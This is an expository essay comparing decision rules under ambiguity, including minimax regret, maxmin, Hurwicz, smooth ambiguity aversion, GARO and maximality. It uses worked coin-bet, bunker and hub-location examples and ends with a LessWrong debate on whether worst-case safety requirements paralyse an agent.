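The regret rule also accepts the favourable coin bets, because it counts a missed opportunity as a loss, as it does with the unknown arm of the bandit. Refusing the heads bet has a regret of 16 if the chance of heads is 0.6, while accepting it has a regret of only 6 if the chance is 0.4.

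The drawback is that regret depends on which other acts are available. Suppose the agent could also build a bunker, which loses 120 under models 1 and 2 but only 90 under model 3. The best loss under model 3 is now 90, so the largest regret becomes 9.9 for the bold act, 10 for the safe act and 120 for the bunker. An agent that must pick a single act switches from safe to bold because of an option it doesn't take, and the hopeless model again determines its choice.

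Decision theorists say that minimizing regret violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example in which a player is indifferent between three of four available moves. If one of those three is removed, the player strictly prefers one of the remaining two to the other. Maxmin expected utility scores each act separately, so removing one never changes how the others rank.

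*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) shows that if a decision has the lowest cost in at least one scenario, someone can always design an extra option that makes it the minimax-regret choice. Anyone who controls the list of options may therefore be able to control the decision. But *Maximin Safety* (2015) explains that an added act cannot affect the ranking unless it is strictly the best in some state, so a clearly inferior decoy has no influence. The bunker affects the ranking only because it is the best act under model 3.

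The regret rule does, however, satisfy a form of the independence axiom that the worst-case rule violates. Mixing every act on the menu with the same extra act shrinks all the differences between them in the same proportion, so the choice stays the same. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) includes this form of independence among its axioms for regret and adds others to characterize a dynamically consistent version of the rule.

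Regret can also fail to distinguish between acts. Guggenberger and colleagues assume that the decision maker cares about a quantile of the outcomes, such as the median, instead of the average. When the sample contains fixed numbers of treated and untreated people, every treatment rule has the largest possible worst-case regret, even rules that ignore the data. If the quantile without treatment is already known, and outcomes run from 0 to 1, the rule that minimizes worst-case regret is never to treat when that quantile is above 1/2 and always to treat when it is below, regardless of the data on the treated people.

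### Smaller sets and softer rules

The agent could instead change the set, for example by using a record of the coin's past tosses. If half landed heads, a standard 95% confidence interval would exclude values below 0.455 after about 465 tosses, and the agent would then accept either bet. Calibrated forecasts can narrow a set similarly.

The agent only needs to limit the probability of the hopeless model, model 3. Suppose the set contains every mixture of the three models that gives model 3 a probability of at most ε. The largest expected losses are then 10 + 89.9ε for the bold act and 2.5 + 97.5ε for the safe one. The bold act has the lower worst-case loss only if ε is above 98.7%, so even a very loose limit keeps the hopeless model from determining the choice.

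When the range of plausible probabilities has a hard boundary, a small shift in that boundary can reverse the decision. An agent whose range for the coin starts at 0.45 refuses the heads bet, while one whose range starts at 0.46 accepts it. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* argues that the range is itself vague, which suggests that there is no sharp cutoff. *Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) avoids a strict division by multiplying the regret under each model by that model's weight. In the bunker example, if model 3 has a weight of 0.1 and the others have a weight of 1, the largest weighted regret is 7.5 for bold and 2.5 for safe, so the agent goes back to the safe act.

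The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that gives weight α to an act's worst expected value and 1 − α to its best. The heads bet scores 16 − 22α, so the agent accepts it if α is below about 0.73. If α is below one half, however, the agent violates uncertainty aversion by preferring the heads bet alone to an even mixture of the two bets that is worth 5 for certain. The rule also doesn't solve the problem of the hopeless model. The bold act has both a better best case and a better worst case than the safe act, so the agent chooses it whatever α is, without taking account of model 2, where the choice matters most.

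Smooth ambiguity aversion takes every model into account. The agent gives each model a weight *wᵢ*, calculates the expected utility *vᵢ* of an act under that model, and averages a concave function of these values. One common version scores the act by

−(1/θ) log Σ *wᵢ* e^(−θ*vᵢ*),

where a larger θ means more aversion. This is the earlier scoring rule for answers that divide raters, with models in place of raters. With equal weights on 0.4 and 0.6, the agent accepts the heads bet until θ reaches about 0.097.

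With equal weights on the three models in the other example, the agent picks the safe act when θ is below about 0.043 and the bold act when it is above. With more aversion to ambiguity, the hopeless model again determines the choice. The smooth rule also requires weights on the models, but the approach began with an agent that had none.

A less demanding option is a prior over sets of models. As in infra-Bayesianism, the agent puts weights on a few broad hypotheses and assumes the worst only within each. Suppose it gives weight *w* to "model 1 or model 2" and the rest to "any of the three". Under the first hypothesis, the safe act's worst case is better by 7.5. Under the second, the worst case for both acts is model 3, where the bold act is better by only 0.1. The agent therefore picks the safe act unless *w* is below 1.3%. If the acts did equally badly under model 3, the second hypothesis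 would not affect the choice.

The cancellation requires that no act helps if the hopeless model is true. Under the second hypothesis, building the bunker has a new worst case, a loss of 120, so the agent doesn't build it. If the second hypothesis were instead that model 3 is certainly true, the bunker would save 10 under that hypothesis, and the agent would build it if *w* were below about 8%.

### Controlling regret at every set size

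All these replies leave the agent to decide how wide its set should be, or how much weight to give a wide one. Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, consider predictions for which nobody knows the right width. For example, a machine-learning model may usually be accurate even though the only provable limit on its error is enormous. A worst-case agent that uses the provable limit effectively ignores the prediction, but one that uses a narrow set has no control over what happens when the prediction is badly wrong.

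They also show that ordinary regret can be more optimistic than the nominal solution, which is the decision an agent would make if it trusted its prediction. In the coin bet, suppose the agent's best estimate of the probability of heads is 0.45, within the range from 0.4 to 0.6. An agent that trusted this estimate would refuse the heads bet, because its expected value is −0.5 cents. Under the regret rule the agent accepts, because the 16 cents it might miss by refusing outweigh the 6 it might lose by accepting.

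Kurtz and van Parys's own example is choosing where to put a hub that serves customers spread over an area, so as to minimise the average squared distance from the hub. The nominal solution puts the hub at the average predicted location. The worst-case solution moves towards the centre of the whole area as the set of possible distributions grows. The regret solution puts the hub at the centre of all the possible average locations. In the case they plot, the regret solution has a higher worst-case average squared distance than the nominal one at every set size, including zero, where the prediction is right.

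The cause is that ordinary regret counts what the agent would miss if the truth turned out better than predicted. Their alternative, adversarial regret, leaves this out. For a given set size, it is

the worst-case loss of the agent's act − the smallest worst-case loss that any act could achieve.

Globalized adversarial regret optimization (GARO) compares the agent's worst-case guarantee with the guarantee of someone who knew the right size for the uncertainty set. It chooses the act that keeps the gap between them small at every size at once. The gap can be absolute or relative to the best achievable worst-case loss.

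The earlier choice between a bold act that loses 10 if a fault occurs and a safe act that always loses 2.5 illustrates this. The chance of a fault is 10% under the reference model, and the set may extend up to any limit between 10% and 100%. An agent that knew the limit would choose the bold act if the limit were below 25% and the safe act if it were above. If the agent doesn't know the limit and chooses the bold act with probability *b*, its adversarial regret is 1.5(1 − *b*) when the limit is 10% and 7.5*b* when it is 100%, and the larger of these is its maximum regret. Setting *b* = 1/6 makes both equal to 1.25, so the agent's guarantee is never more than 1.25 worse than the best possible one.

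| Rule | Probability of the bold act |
|---|---|
| Trust the 10% prediction | 1 |
| Worst case, with a limit of 100% | 0 |
| Ordinary regret, with the chance of a fault anywhere from 0 to 100% | 1/4 |
| GARO, absolute gap | 1/6 |
| GARO, relative gap | 1/3 |

Minimizing ordinary regret leads to bolder choices than GARO with an absolute gap, because ordinary regret also counts the 2.5 that the safe act would waste in a world without faults. GARO with a relative gap is bolder still, because it gives a gap of the same size more weight when the best achievable loss is small, which is when the prediction is nearly right. Its worst-case loss is at most twice the best achievable worst-case loss at every set size.

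In their experiments, Kurtz and van Parys found that GARO gave a better trade-off between average and worst-case performance on new data. But GARO only finds the smallest gap available, which may still be large. In a version of the hub problem where customers can be arbitrarily far away, no location keeps the absolute gap finite, and the relative gap is useless because the best worst-case cost is infinite. For such cases, Kurtz and van Parys let the permitted gap grow with the size of the error. The designer has to choose how fast it may grow, and so must still judge how much to fear large errors.

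### Does safety under every model lead to paralysis?

In the LessWrong discussion, Kaarel objected more broadly that if a set is so wide that the agent needs no real judgement about probabilities, every act looks catastrophic, and the agent ends up choosing the least catastrophic one. Kaarel thought that requiring an act to have a low probability of harm "regardless of what the world is like" would lead to complete paralysis, and suspected that plans for safe AI by the researchers davidad and Yoshua Bengio sometimes rely on such requirements.

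The three-model example supports the complaint. If the agent may act only when its loss is at most 5 under every model, it can choose neither act, because both lose about 100 under model 3. The absolute safety limit causes this problem. The ordinary worst-case rule always ranks the acts, however bad they are, though it may do so for a trivial reason.

DiGiovanni was defending a different rule, called maximality. *A note against the maximality rule* defines it as strictly preferring one act to another if and only if it has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. This gives up the axiom that the agent can compare any two acts. Accepting and refusing the heads bet are then both permissible, since each is better under some distribution. Kaarel objected that almost everything becomes permissible if the set is wide enough.

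DiGiovanni agreed that this result is strange and disturbing for someone trying to do the most good over the very long term. But he attributed it to that goal, and thought it a mistake to adjust beliefs to avoid uncomfortable conclusions. An agent with several permissible acts can look for further principles to narrow them down. This is a fair defence of the beliefs, but an agent that has to act today still needs such a principle.

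One solution is to bound the set of probabilities the agent considers. Another commenter, JBlack, suggested that an agent with no reason to choose exact weights for its hypotheses may still have good reason to limit them, and that these limits allow many more comparisons. In the example, if the probability of model 3 is at most 2.5%, the safe act's worst expected loss is 2.5 + 97.5 × 0.025, or about 4.9, which is within the limit of 5, so the agent can act.

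Another option is to name a default act and require only that the agent do no worse than the default under any model. The default itself always passes this test. A hopeless model also loses most of its influence on the choice, because the default does badly under it too. If the safe act is the default, the bold act fails because it loses 7.5 more than the safe act under model 2, not because of model 3.

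An agent can stick with its default too readily. If refusing is the default, the agent never accepts the heads bet, because accepting is worse when the chance of heads is 0.4. But refusing or waiting may also do harm, and Soares points out that inaction is a choice too. A poor default also weakens the test. If the default loses 2.5, 50 and 100 under the three models, both the bold and the safe act pass, even though the bold act loses four times as much as the safe act under model 2.
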